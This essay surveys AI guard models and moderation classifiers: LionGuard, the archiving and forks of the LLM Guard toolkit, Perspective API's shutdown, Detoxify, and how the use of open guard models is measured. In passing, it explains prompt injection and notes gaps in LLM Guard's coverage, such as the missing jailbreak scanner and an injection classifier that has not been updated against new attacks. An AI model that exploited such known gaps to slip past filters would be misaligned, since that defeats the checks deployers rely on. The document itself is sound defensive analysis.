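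The main objection to LionGuard is that a government that can punish speech also decides what its classifier treats as harmful. LionGuard 2's instructions define illegal misconduct by Singapore law, which requires a permit for most public protests. Read literally, they would class a question about organising a protest without a permit as unsafe. To find abusive comments for the first version, Foo and Khoo searched for threads on topics including a presidential election, an opposition politician and Pink Dot, an annual gay rights rally. They didn't label those threads unsafe as a whole, and neither version has a category for political speech. But the full training data is private, and no published test checks whether LionGuard flags criticism of the government more often than praise.

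Meta and OpenAI make similar choices without answering to any electorate, and GovTech at least publishes its definitions. The effect of its choices depends on where LionGuard is used. If a government chatbot wrongly refuses a question, the citizen can still discuss the subject elsewhere. The government would have much more power if it required private platforms to use LionGuard, though GovTech presents the model only as an optional tool for developers.

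AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes a second publicly backed guard model, SEA-Guard, for Southeast Asian languages, as GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports. A group that rejected GovTech's definition of hate could also train its own version of LionGuard 2, with sexuality restored to the definition. Training would take a minute or two, but the group would first have to collect and label its own comments, because GovTech has released only 8% of the training texts.

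## LLM Guard, a toolkit archived after its maker was acquired

GovTech keeps LionGuard up to date partly because its own applications need it. LLM Guard, a free toolkit for filtering a language model's inputs and outputs, came from start-ups that planned to sell a commercial version. A larger security company bought the business in 2025, and the toolkit's repository became read-only a year later.

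### Scanners built around other people's models

Developers install LLM Guard as a Python library and choose which of its checks, called scanners, to run. The documentation that Ecosyste.ms copied in October 2025 lists 15 scanners for prompts and 21 for replies. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* counts 20 for replies, leaving out one that blocks code.

In Cankurt's example, a prompt contains a name and a credit card number. One scanner replaces both with placeholders, and two others check the text for toxicity and prompt injection. If either flags the prompt, the application rejects it. Otherwise the language model receives the version with placeholders, and another scanner puts the real details back into the reply. All scanning happens on the deployer's own machines.

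Some scanners follow fixed rules, such as counting tokens or checking that a reply is valid JSON. Others run small classifiers, many of which came from outside the project. Protect AI's *Changelog* lists a toxicity model from the company Unitary, as well as models individual users had published on Hugging Face for spotting malicious links and identifying languages. Protect AI hosted copies of such models in a format that let them run faster on ordinary processors. When a scanner did badly, the developers often switched to a different model.

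The developers trained their own classifier to detect prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in an email that an AI assistant will later summarise. According to Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner*, the classifier is a version of DeBERTa, a small Microsoft language model, further trained on injections and normal prompts. The deployer sets the detection threshold, which is 0.5 in the documentation's example. A check takes about 104 milliseconds on a CPU with the model in its faster format, and about 8 milliseconds on a GPU.

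The developers deliberately left a gap in this classifier's coverage of jailbreaks. In September 2023 they removed a separate jailbreak scanner because it duplicated the prompt injection scanner. They then took most jailbreaks out of the training data for the second version of the injection classifier. Protect AI's *NEW to LLM Guard* explains that jailbreaks should have their own model and tells readers to "stay tuned". The changelog shows no jailbreak scanner in any later release, so deployers of the final version have no scanner trained mainly to catch jailbreaks.

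### Releases slowed before the sale

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2023 | Laiyer AI, a start-up, creates the repository |
| 7 August 2023 | First release |
| 31 January 2024 | Protect AI announces that it has bought Laiyer AI |
| 23 April 2024 | Version 0.3.12 introduces the second injection classifier |
| 22 August 2024 | Version 0.3.15 |
| 28 April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks agrees to buy Protect AI |
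| 19 May 2025 | Version 0.3.16, the last release |
| 22 July 2025 | Palo Alto Networks completes the purchase |
| 13 October 2025 | Last code upload that Ecosyste.ms recorded |
| 9 July 2026 | The repository becomes read-only |

The release dates come from the changelog. The buyers announced both acquisitions, in statements by Protect AI (2024) and in Palo Alto Networks' *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025). The evidence for the last two rows is weaker. DEV.co's *llm-guard* lists an update on 15 December 2025 that may not have changed any code. beam's *protectai/llm-guard*, an undated tracking page, puts the last change two months before its snapshot, and that change could have been the archiving notice.

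*LLM Guard Is Archived*, an article by Ben for Grepture, is the source for the exact day of archiving. Grepture sells a replacement for the toolkit. Cankurt confirms that the repository was read-only by 25 October 2026 and relays a notice from Protect AI stating that it no longer maintains the toolkit or its Hugging Face models.

The slowdown began before 2025, although Ben places it in 2025 and early 2026. The project had 17 releases in the last five months of 2023, seven in 2024 and one in 2025. (The changelog dates one of the 2024 releases to January 2023, before the project existed.) Nearly nine months passed between the last two releases, mostly before the sale to Palo Alto Networks was announced. RepositoryStats' *protectai / llm-guard* shows no code changes for three months around the start of 2025.

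The injection classifier stopped changing even sooner. The developers replaced the scanner's default model four times between September 2023 and April 2024, then made no further replacements. The last default model was more than two years old when the repository was archived.

One likely reason is that Protect AI had begun to reserve its best work for commercial partners. When it released the second classifier, it announced that it would train more accurate models, able to handle longer texts, only for them. A hosted version had been planned from early on. In Help Net Security's *LLM Guard*, Oleksandr Yaremchuk, one of the toolkit's creators, promised one within about a month.

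The project also depended heavily on one person. Ecosyste.ms counted 479 code changes by 16 contributors, and its measure of how the work was distributed implies that one of them made 384, or 80%. The project seems to have had little outside help, since automated tools had submitted 118 of the 140 proposed changes by mid-2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / protectai / llm-guard issue stats*. If the main developer moved to the paid product, the free one would have lost most of its labour at once.

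Maintenance can continue after a change of owner, as it did when Protect AI bought Laiyer AI and a new classifier followed within three months. But Palo Alto Networks wanted Protect AI's team and technology for Prisma AIRS, its paid AI security platform, and Palo Alto Networks (2025) reported in October that the integration was complete. Its announcement that it had completed the Protect AI purchase doesn't mention LLM Guard. Continuing to improve LLM Guard would have meant offering a free partial substitute for Prisma AIRS.

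Reported downloads of LLM Guard rose about twentyfold, so lack of demand doesn't explain the decision to archive it. Protect AI reported 13,000 downloads over 30 days in early 2024, and pepy.tech's *llm-guard* later counted 269,747 over 30 days. The later figure includes automated installations and may predate the archiving, but it comes from after the last release.

### What archiving changed for deployers

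Existing installations of LLM Guard still work, and developers can still install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI). The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code. But the repository no longer accepts code or bug reports, and nobody at Protect AI will fix the library, retrain its classifiers or help deployers when it keeps blocking harmless messages.

New users can easily miss that the toolkit is archived. Its PyPI page, Protect AI's *LLM Guard*, contains the statement "we're constantly improving and updating the repository". PyPI takes that description from the latest release, so the statement will stay until someone with access publishes another release. A developer who installs the toolkit with a single command never sees the archive notice in the repository.

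The last release fixed two scanners that removed only the first occurrence of a forbidden text. If a prompt contained the same customer number twice, for example, the second copy would have reached the language model. In the quarter that pepy.tech covers, about 39% of downloads were of versions older than this fix. Deployers who upgrade have to check every threshold again, because the release changed how the toolkit calculates risk scores, and they can no longer ask the maintainers what changed.

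In mid-2024, the developers took an average of 15 days to close an issue. The number of open issues grew before the repository was archived, from 29 in May 2025 to 37 on a later DEV.co page. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / protectai/llm-guard issues and pull requests* lists a 2024 request for German support in the injection classifier, which would have required new training examples.

Ben argues that archiving a project is more honest than silently neglecting it, and this seems right. Deployers of LLM Guard at least know that they have to maintain it themselves or stop using it, while those who use Llama Guard still don't know whether to expect another version.

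### Old code and old detectors

LLM Guard relies on dozens of other packages, and researchers keep finding security holes in them. The final version doesn't support Python 3.13 or later. Users tend to notice these problems because an installation fails or a security tool warns about a vulnerable package. A competent programmer can usually fix them without knowing anything about prompt injection.

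A detector gives no warning when it falls behind new attacks, and a drop in flagged prompts could mean either fewer attacks or more misses. Protect AI recognised this problem when it released the second classifier, calling language model security "a moving target" and saying that training was cheap enough to allow updates as often as every week.

The detector that Piet and colleagues trained on one month of prompts became clearly worse over the next nine months. They didn't test LLM Guard's classifier, which may have declined faster or slower. Protect AI trained that classifier on broader data, but it has gone more than three times as long without an update.

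Since April 2024, each release of LLM Guard has specified the exact revision of every model it loads, which protects deployers from unexpected changes in their results. Repairing the software therefore wouldn't automatically bring in a better detector. If somebody published better weights, deployers would have to change the library's settings or wait for a new release to use them.

LLM Guard's scanners will become outdated at different rates. A token counter will return the same counts in ten years. The scanner for passwords and access keys will miss key formats that companies introduce later, as Ben points out, but a programmer can add a pattern for each. Updating the injection classifier requires new attack examples, retraining and a test for false alarms. Deployers who use only the simple scanners therefore have much less reason to replace LLM Guard quickly than those who rely on it to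 stop attacks.

### The forks and what they repair

Because the licence allows it, other developers have published forks, which are independently maintained copies of the code. The most visible is *llm-guardrails-maintained*. Its PyPI page shows a single personal account with no other packages, and the code is hosted under one developer's GitHub account, Nikhilsinghbora.

PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails* lists what this developer has done by version 0.3.18:

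- closed security holes in two packages that the toolkit depends on
- fixed faults in the scanners for personal data, prompt injection and malicious links
- added support for Python 3.13 and 3.14
- added a scanner with at least ten built-in patterns for threats to AI agents
- made it possible to change a scanner's sensitivity without reloading its model

These improvements are useful and address much of what goes wrong with old code, but the list includes no retrained model. The fix to the injection scanner changed how it loads its tokenizer. This lets the old classifier run, but it doesn't train the classifier to detect new attacks. The pattern-based scanner can catch some newer attacks if their wording matches one of its patterns.

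The company Akto maintains a second fork, *akto-llm-guard*. DepScope lists it at version 0.3.17 with 125 downloads a week, a tiny fraction of the original's. The first fork also had a version 0.3.17, and Protect AI's changelog has an empty entry for a version 0.3.17 that Protect AI never released. Deployers who report a fault in "version 0.3.17" therefore have to name the package too.

Some developers have worked on the classifier separately. HikmaAI's *INT8 ONNX export of protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2026) is a 233-megabyte compressed copy, half the original size, and states that "no retraining was performed". Hugging Face's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1* describes a version that an outside developer trained further on 546 public examples. Combined with other detectors, it still missed about 23% of 1,000 attack prompts from a hacking game by the security company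 Lakera. Anyone can retrain the classifier, but this developer used far fewer examples than the more than 300,000 prompts Protect AI had collected.

Protect AI never published that collection. In the Hugging Face thread *Details of training dataset(s)*, a user named timesler asked what data the second classifier was trained on. A developer named Oleksandr replied that the data combined public datasets with custom injections based on research and community feedback, and that the project was balancing transparency with confidentiality. A later request to release the data has no visible answer. Users had reported attacks that the first classifier missed, and the developers made examples from those reports, but a fork can't use those examples.

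Anyone who forks LLM Guard gets the code under the MIT licence and the classifier's weights under Apache 2.0, and can sell both or build a new product on them. But the people who understood how the classifier failed went to Palo Alto Networks with the rest of Protect AI's team. Anyone maintaining a fork also doesn't get the daily questions and complaints from the project's Slack channel, which Protect AI credited with showing where the first classifier fell short.

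The fork's developer also has no right to publish under the original package name, so installing or updating "llm-guard" from PyPI still provides Protect AI's last release, without the fork's repairs. The fork's PyPI page for version 0.3.17 even told users to install "llm-guard", which would have given them the unrepaired original. The developer corrected the command in the next version, but a deployer still has to learn that the fork exists, decide whether to trust a security component published from one person's account, and replace the package by hand.

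## The withdrawal of Perspective API

Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective API, will shut it down on 31 December 2026. The free service scores how toxic a comment is. Jigsaw runs the models itself and has never released the current weights, so nobody else can copy them to keep the service going, as developers can with LLM Guard's code and classifier. The closure is therefore a good case for examining what open weights would have changed for the websites that use Perspective and for the researchers who adopted it as their standard measure of toxicity.

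Jigsaw called Perspective "open source" in 2021, but it released only the material around the models. Jigsaw's *Research* lists public datasets, academic papers and code for tools that call the service, including the moderation tool that The New York Times uses.

### How much came to depend on it

Jigsaw launched Perspective in February 2017, with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia as its first testers, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). A website sent in a comment and got back a number between 0 and 1. The service was free and responded in about a tenth of a second.

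Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective received 500 million requests a day. Cofina, a Portuguese media company, said Perspective had cut its human moderation by 60%, and the gaming platform FACEIT saw 20% fewer toxic messages. These are partners' success stories in a press release, but they show how much some companies relied on the scores in their daily work. Traffic may have grown considerably since then. Jigsaw's undated page *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* gives almost two billion uses a day and more than 1,000 partners.

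Some of the demand came from AI developers. Around 2021, Jigsaw's engineers noticed sudden spikes in requests as companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic checked how toxic their models were. Lucy Vasserman, Perspective's lead engineer, recalled in an interview excerpted by OODA Loop that some customers wanted billions of texts scored within a day or a week.

Researchers also came to rely on Perspective API. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it.

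| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A detector to compare with other detectors | 83 |
| Grading or testing language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering text used to train language models | 29 |
| Critiques of Perspective itself | 18 |

140 of these papers used Perspective to take measurements, so any error in its scores could directly affect their findings. The total of 241 papers is probably too low, since the researchers could not obtain 57 of the papers they looked for and found 12 of the 241 only by tracing the sources of datasets. The split between uses is less certain, because one person sorted the papers and a language model used as a check agreed on the type of use 80% of the time.

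### Results that changed after publication

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. It announced some updates in an online group but said that it couldn't announce them all. Retraining was reasonable because slang and coded insults change, but researchers couldn't tell which model had produced a given score.

When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in 2023, they reported that 49% fewer prompts were labelled toxic, although their counts give a drop of 46%. The drop was larger in the most toxic group, where only about 5,200 of the 25,000 full sentences that the dataset's creators had chosen for scoring at least 0.75 still did.

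Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored texts from 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that ranks models on toxicity and other tests. Thirteen models got a different score, and 24 changed rank because a model can move when other models' scores change. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd when its measured share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, although the model and its outputs had not changed. HELM had been running for only about six months, so even fairly recent scores weren't safe to compare.

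Retraining Perspective could also make a new method look better than it was, because later versions tended to give lower toxicity scores. The paper introducing UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, compared UDDIA's new scores with older methods' scores copied from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored all the texts with the same version of Perspective, UDDIA did worse relative to the other methods than it had in the published comparison.

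Their remedy was to rescore every text at the same time before comparing methods, which researchers can do only while the service exists. From January 2027, nobody will be able to check a published Perspective score by running the text again.

### What a score of 0.8 meant

According to Perspective's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this because Jigsaw scaled the scores using a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. A score therefore reflects the model's confidence for a mix of toxic and non-toxic comments that hardly any real website has.

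A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Assume that the score $s$ is the correct probability that a comment is toxic when half of all comments are. On a website where the toxic share is $p$, the probability $q$ for the same comment is given by

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Score | Half of comments toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 31% | 4% |
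| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |

A moderator on a polite forum who took a Perspective score of 0.9 to mean that a comment was almost certainly toxic would be badly wrong. The scores could still usefully rank comments for review, which is how The New York Times used them. They were much less suitable for estimating how much of a website's discussion was toxic, because the estimate depended on the threshold, which researchers chose study by study and often didn't report.

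Researchers also used the scores to measure things Jigsaw had not designed them to measure. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 against human judgments of political incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult after that point had no effect on the score. Its documentation did not mention this limit.

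### Biases without a traceable cause

Roberts (2017) reported in *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* that critics warned early on that the tool could reproduce sexism and racism. In Jigsaw's early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity.

Jigsaw could investigate that failure because it had the training data. According to slides hosted by Data Council, the examples were imbalanced, and Jigsaw addressed this by adding 4,620 non-toxic texts from Wikipedia articles to a dataset of 127,820. Jigsaw made the problem public and later ran a public competition on it, which few companies would have done.

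Outsiders kept finding biases in later versions. Perspective over-flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs, and it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. One abusive word scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* describes another test, in which Perspective correctly classified only 15.6–18.4% of the comments that condemned hate speech while quoting or referring to it.

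Hartmann and colleagues point out that nobody outside Jigsaw could explain such results. Jigsaw had not adequately documented who labelled the comments, what instructions they followed or which comments they saw, and any of these might have been the cause. A website that raised its threshold to reduce false alarms would still have treated dialects differently.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that its closed competitors may be worse. They also cite a test on Twitter posts from a representative day, in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still beat the academic models.

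### The same tool as filter and examiner

Google and DeepMind have used Perspective to remove toxic text from language model training data. If the filter wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, it removes ordinary sentences in that dialect, and a model trained on the remaining text may understand the dialect's speakers less well. Researchers often also used Perspective to evaluate the finished models. These evaluations would repeat the filter's mistake by giving good scores to models that avoided the dialect.

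Some researchers also used Perspective's scores as training labels for new toxicity classifiers, then evaluated those classifiers against Perspective. A good result showed that a classifier had learned to match Perspective's scores, which only partly reflect what readers find toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that this loop amplified the errors. The mechanism is plausible, and others have shown that such filtering removes some groups' language disproportionately. But the survey didn't measure how much worse any particular model became. Measuring that would require training two models that differ only in the filter and testing both with human judges.

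### Why Jigsaw is closing it

Jigsaw announced the closure to users by email around the start of 2026. The GitHub user qixils (2026) reproduced the email on 8 January in *Add Perspective API*, a proposal to add Perspective to a list of discontinued Google products. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the company accepted requests for access or higher limits until February and won't provide direct help with migration.

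Jigsaw gives two reasons for the withdrawal: advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone toxicity tool, and its mission has shifted to new challenges. The first reason is fair as far as moderation is concerned. In 2017, a small publisher had few other ways to screen comments automatically. It can now give its own rules to a general-purpose model or use an open model that takes a policy as input. Jigsaw also ran the service free for almost ten years and gave users about a year to leave.

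Jigsaw's reason for the withdrawal is weaker for research. A social scientist who has tracked a forum since 2019 needs the same instrument next year, so a better model is not a substitute. Jigsaw also gives no figures for the fall in demand. Its claim of almost two billion uses a day suggests that considerable demand remained, although a few large AI companies may have accounted for much of it.

### What one forum company is switching to

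Discourse, which makes forum software, offered a Perspective plugin. It could warn people before they posted a comment that scored above a threshold, such as 0.85, and send posts that scored above a higher threshold to moderators. In the plugin's support thread, Discourse now directs customers to its own AI product, which lets forums use a general-purpose model to review posts. A staff member said a newer option, which uses "decision models" in automated workflows, is very cheap and included in every hosting plan.

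The change gives moderators more control. Perspective applied one definition of toxicity to every website, whereas a gaming forum and a bereavement group can now each describe what they want removed. But the old thresholds don't carry over to the new model, so each forum has to test its settings again. Forums that run the software on their own servers don't automatically get the models included in the hosting plans.

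On 4 January, eisammy (2026) wrote in *Discourse Google Perspective API* that Gemini Flash 2.0, a general-purpose Google model, wasn't good enough for their community and that Perspective was their only toxicity tool. They were told that this version was long out of date and that they should try the current one. The newer model may well have solved the problem, but a forum that follows this advice still depends on a company that replaces its models, and has to test each new one.

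Software for testing AI models needs changes too. The toolkit garak includes detectors that send text to Perspective, and these will stop working unless somebody connects them to another classifier. OpenAI's free moderation service could replace Perspective, but Hartmann and colleagues warn that users would then depend on it as they did on Perspective. The service has thirteen fixed categories, and OpenAI can change which model its standard name refers to.

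### Detoxify, the open alternative

Detoxify is the most widely used open substitute for Perspective API. The company Unitary trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions. Anyone can download it and run it without sending comments to another company. LLM Guard also uses one of Unitary's toxicity models.

The multilingual model handles seven languages (English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian), while Perspective supports 18. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi among the 18, so forums in any of those four would need another tool. The multilingual model does add Turkish, which Perspective doesn't support.

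Unitary's *Detoxify* reports that, given a random toxic comment and a random harmless one, the multilingual model scores the toxic one higher 89% of the time in Italian and 97% in Turkish. These figures come from competition test sets, and Unitary trained the model partly on translated comments. GovTech's experience with machine-translated Tamil suggests that such training can miss how speakers of a language insult one another.

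Detoxify also inherited Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Annotators judged whether a comment was rude or disrespectful and likely to make someone leave a discussion. It is doubtful that toxicity generally drives people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Unitary warns that Detoxify will probably treat any comment with swearing as toxic, whatever its tone, and that this could disadvantage vulnerable minorities. A forum that moves from Perspective to Detoxify will keep some of the same errors.

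Detoxify is maintained in much the same way as LLM Guard's forks. Unitary updated the software for current versions of Python and other components on 14 October 2026, but the newest weights it lists date from October 2021. The training comments are older still. Many came from Civil Comments, a platform that closed in 2017, and the rest from Wikipedia discussion pages. Jigsaw continued to retrain Perspective after 2021, so updates to the closed service could have covered insults that became common in 2022. Detoxify would need further training to cover them.

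Publishing weights didn't fully solve the problem of versions either. On the Hugging Face page for one of the models, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, Unitary warns that the copies there give different results from the Detoxify library. A researcher who reports only that a study "used Detoxify" therefore hasn't identified which copy it used. Unitary also sells access to the models as a hosted service (*Detoxify endpoints*). Customers of that service depend on Unitary much as Perspective's users depended on Jigsaw, but if it closed, they could download the weights and run the models themselves.

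### What open weights would have changed

Open weights would have helped most with repeating old measurements. A research group could have stored one version of Perspective and used it for years, or scored two methods' outputs with the same copy. This would have required Jigsaw to publish each version as it retrained the model. Releasing only the final weights this month would let people repeat measurements from late 2026, but it wouldn't recover the version used to score RealToxicityPrompts in 2020.

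Hartmann and colleagues have preserved some of Perspective's scores, which would otherwise be lost with the closure. Between May and August 2026, they ran 77 datasets through the service and published scores for 5.9 million texts. The archive leaves out the texts themselves, so users have to match the scores to the original datasets, some of which contain social media posts that may since have disappeared. It gives developers of new classifiers a common baseline, but it has no scores for comments outside those datasets. Jigsaw could also have changed the model during the three months of collection, and the service gives no version number, so the researchers recorded the time of each request.

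With an open release, websites could have kept running the tool on their own servers after the closure. They could also have checked private messages, an option in the Discourse plugin, without sending them to Google. They would have had to pay for the computing themselves, which a large publisher could easily do, but a volunteer forum might have found a cheap hosted model simpler.

If Perspective's weights had been released, auditors could have run millions of test sentences without limits and examined which words most affected a score. But they would still have needed the training examples, the labelling instructions and some information about the labellers to find out why African-American English scored too high. Releasing the weights also wouldn't have stopped anyone from using Perspective both to filter training data and to evaluate the resulting model.

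Keeping Perspective's weights secret did little to stop abusers from testing messages against the model, because Jigsaw already had a public demonstration that gave people feedback on toxicity as they typed.

Opening the weights would not have funded the work of labelling new slang, adding a nineteenth language or answering complaints. Detoxify's weights have been open throughout, but its newest listed version is five years old. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers should own and fund such tools jointly, and set out ten requirements for doing so. More immediately, they ask Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the labelling guidelines and the remaining data on how scores were distributed, or to hand the project to a group able to maintain it. Meta made such a transfer in 2022, when it handed Dynabench, its platform for collecting test examples, to MLCommons.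 Jigsaw's closure notice mentions no transfer, only that "various tools" inspired by Perspective are available.

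## Who uses open guard models

Jigsaw could count every request to Perspective API because it ran the service. The publisher of an open guard model can't see what happens after a download, so people often cite download counts as evidence of use. In December 2025, Chang and colleagues supported ROOST's claim that developers need safety models by pointing to an image classifier from the company Falcons.ai. It was the second most downloaded model on Hugging Face, with 90.5 million downloads a month. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, then about six weeks old, had just over 40,000.

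### The Falcons.ai image classifier

The classifier sorts images into "normal" and "nsfw" (not safe for work, here meaning sexually explicit). It has 86 million parameters, less than 1% as many as Llama Guard 4. According to Middle East AI News' *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads* (2025), Falcons.ai trained it on 80,000 curated images and released it under the Apache 2.0 licence. The images are proprietary, so outsiders can't check how well they cover drawings, AI-generated pictures or different skin tones.

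The maintainer's location is unclear. Falcons.ai says it is headquartered in the United States, but Middle East AI News places it in Ras Al Khaimah, in the United Arab Emirates. As of June 2026, Hugging Face listed the model's latest update as 6 April 2025, and that update may have changed only the documentation.

*KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier and several competitors on 1,054 images from the sexual category of UnsafeBench, a public test set. Of these, 683 were labelled unsafe. The false positive rates below are calculated from the paper's other figures.

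| Model | Recall | Precision | Implied false positive rate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcons.ai | 41% | 91% | 7% | 7 ms |
| Freepik | 76% | 87% | 21% | 16 ms |
| LlavaGuard | 83% | 86% | 25% | 4,138 ms |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 94% | 65% | about 90% | 1,136 ms |
| KidsNanny, full system | 89% | 83% | 33% | 120 ms |

The Falcons.ai classifier missed 405 of the 683 unsafe images. It classified 59% of the images correctly, whereas a filter that flagged everything would have got 65% right. But it raised far fewer false alarms than the others. Panchal and colleagues make KidsNanny, a competing product, and acknowledge the conflict of interest. They used the models' default settings, so a lower threshold might have caught more unsafe images. UnsafeBench may also define sexual content more broadly than Falcons.ai does.

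*MONET* (2026), which presents an image dataset for training image generators, gives almost the opposite impression. Its developers removed sexual images with three detectors, including one they call Falcon, which is apparently the same classifier. They found it "highly conservative" because many of the images it rejected were only mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe.

Both findings can be true, because a filter can miss most sexual images while many of the images it rejects are harmless. About 65% of the images in the UnsafeBench test were unsafe, but most of the roughly 121 million images that MONET's developers started with were probably harmless. Panchal and colleagues measured a false positive rate of about 1% for every filter on pictures without people. Even at that rate, a filter would reject more than a million harmless images from a collection of this size.

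### What counts as a download

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for certain files in its repository, by default a small configuration file, according to its *Models Download Stats* page. The count includes both requests that fetch the file and requests for information about it, which software can use to check whether its saved copy is up to date. A program that already has the model can therefore add another "download" each time it starts. The public figures do not exclude repeat downloads by the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*.

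A count of 90.5 million requests a month doesn't show how many organisations use the model. It works out at about 35 requests a second, which could come from 15,000 organisations each loading the model 200 times a day, or from one very large service starting 35 fresh copies every second.

Lambert and Brand (2026) warn in *The ATOM Report* that automated software tests, bots and repeated fetches inflate download counts, particularly for small models. They still found that downloads of the leading open language models followed the same trends as other measures of use. This supports using downloads to compare large model families over time, but it is much weaker evidence that a small classifier's download count reflects its popularity.

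The Falcons.ai count has also varied widely. The first figure below covers 28 days and comes from Middle East AI News, ROOST cited the second, and the last two come from Hugging Face listings.

| Date | Downloads in about a month |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | 50.8 million |
| December 2025 | 90.5 million |
| March 2026 | 45.7 million |
| June 2026 | 9.0 million |

The download count fell by 90% in about six months. A few heavy users may have begun storing their own copies or switched to another model, or Hugging Face may have changed how it counts downloads. Any of these seems more likely than nine in ten websites having stopped filtering images. If a few users did cause the fall, they had also accounted for most of the 90.5 million downloads.

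Users can also "like" a model on Hugging Face, which takes a deliberate click. Likes for the Falcons.ai classifier rose from 989 to about 1,110 between March and June 2026, while monthly downloads fell by 80%. Likes accumulate, so the total would rarely fall even if people lost interest. But likes and downloads often diverge for other models too. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.36 between them across 66,909 models.

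*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used deduplicated download records from Hugging Face's internal data, which it describes as more precise than the public figures. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a forum user reported that some public all-time totals had fallen from one day to the next, which should never happen with a cumulative count.

### Deployers that the count misses

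Download counts can also understate use, because a company can download a guard model once, store it on its own servers and check millions of messages without contacting Hugging Face again. Use through cloud services that keep their own copies can go uncounted too.

Replicate, which runs models for customers, had run the Falcons.ai classifier 61.5 million times by mid-2025, according to Replicate's *nsfw_image_detection*. This is better evidence of use than a download count, because each run means that someone submitted an image. Replicate's version dated from late 2023, so it didn't include whatever Falcons.ai changed in April 2025. Customers of a hosted service depend on both the maintainer and the host for updates.

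Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes a service that passes messages between an application and its language model. The service's filtering feature runs on Llama Guard, and customers can adjust the settings for each hazard category. Thousands of applications could use Llama Guard this way while adding only a few requests from Cloudflare to Meta's download count.

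NVIDIA also offers guard models through its own catalogue. In April 2026 it showed these figures beside four of them:

| Model | Figure shown | How NVIDIA offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 607,000 | Hosted |
| NemoGuard topic control | 549,000 | Download |
| Llama Guard 4 | 495,000 | Hosted |
| NemoGuard jailbreak detector | 79,590 | Download |

The listing gives no unit, so the figures can't be compared with Hugging Face's. If they are monthly requests, the Llama Guard 4 figure is about 11 a minute, which a single busy chatbot could generate.

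Some small deployers run the models themselves. romulasry (2026) wrote on a forum for Drupal, a free system for building websites, that they were using the Falcons.ai classifier to block unsuitable uploads but kept getting an error. They had filed a bug report and emailed the maker of a video about it, but had received no reply to either. This is only one website, but it shows how a deployer can be left without support when different people make the model and the software around it.

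### Research and cleaning training data

Much of the documented use of guard models is for purposes other than blocking messages. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied nonconsensual sexual images of real people that users of the forum 4chan had made with AI. The researchers first ran the Falcons.ai classifier on the images they had collected and discarded those it labelled safe. They then used other detectors to check the rest for signs of AI generation, and counted 15,902 such images.

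Images the first classifier missed never reached the later detectors. If its recall was as low as in the UnsafeBench test, the true number would be well over twice as high. The classifier may have done better here, since images on a board for explicit requests are probably easier to recognise than borderline ones.

Researchers also use guard models to check other filters. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) describes running Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge on 257,210 sentences that had passed all four of the training data filters it tested. The guard models flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of them. Many of the flagged sentences concerned subjects that the filters weren't designed to detect, such as privacy and intellectual property.

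These projects show that guard models are useful beyond moderation, but they make download counts even harder to interpret. MONET's developers could have screened their whole collection with one downloaded copy, while a website that reloads the same classifier every hour would add 720 downloads a month. Probably nobody will notice when a filter wrongly removes a picture from training data, either, whereas a live filter that wrongly blocks a picture annoys the person who posted it, who may be able to appeal.

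### Surveys and application code

In May 2026, SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Of those using open models, 51% ran them in products that real users rely on, or about 40% of everyone surveyed. The published results don't include how many of these developers also ran a guard model.

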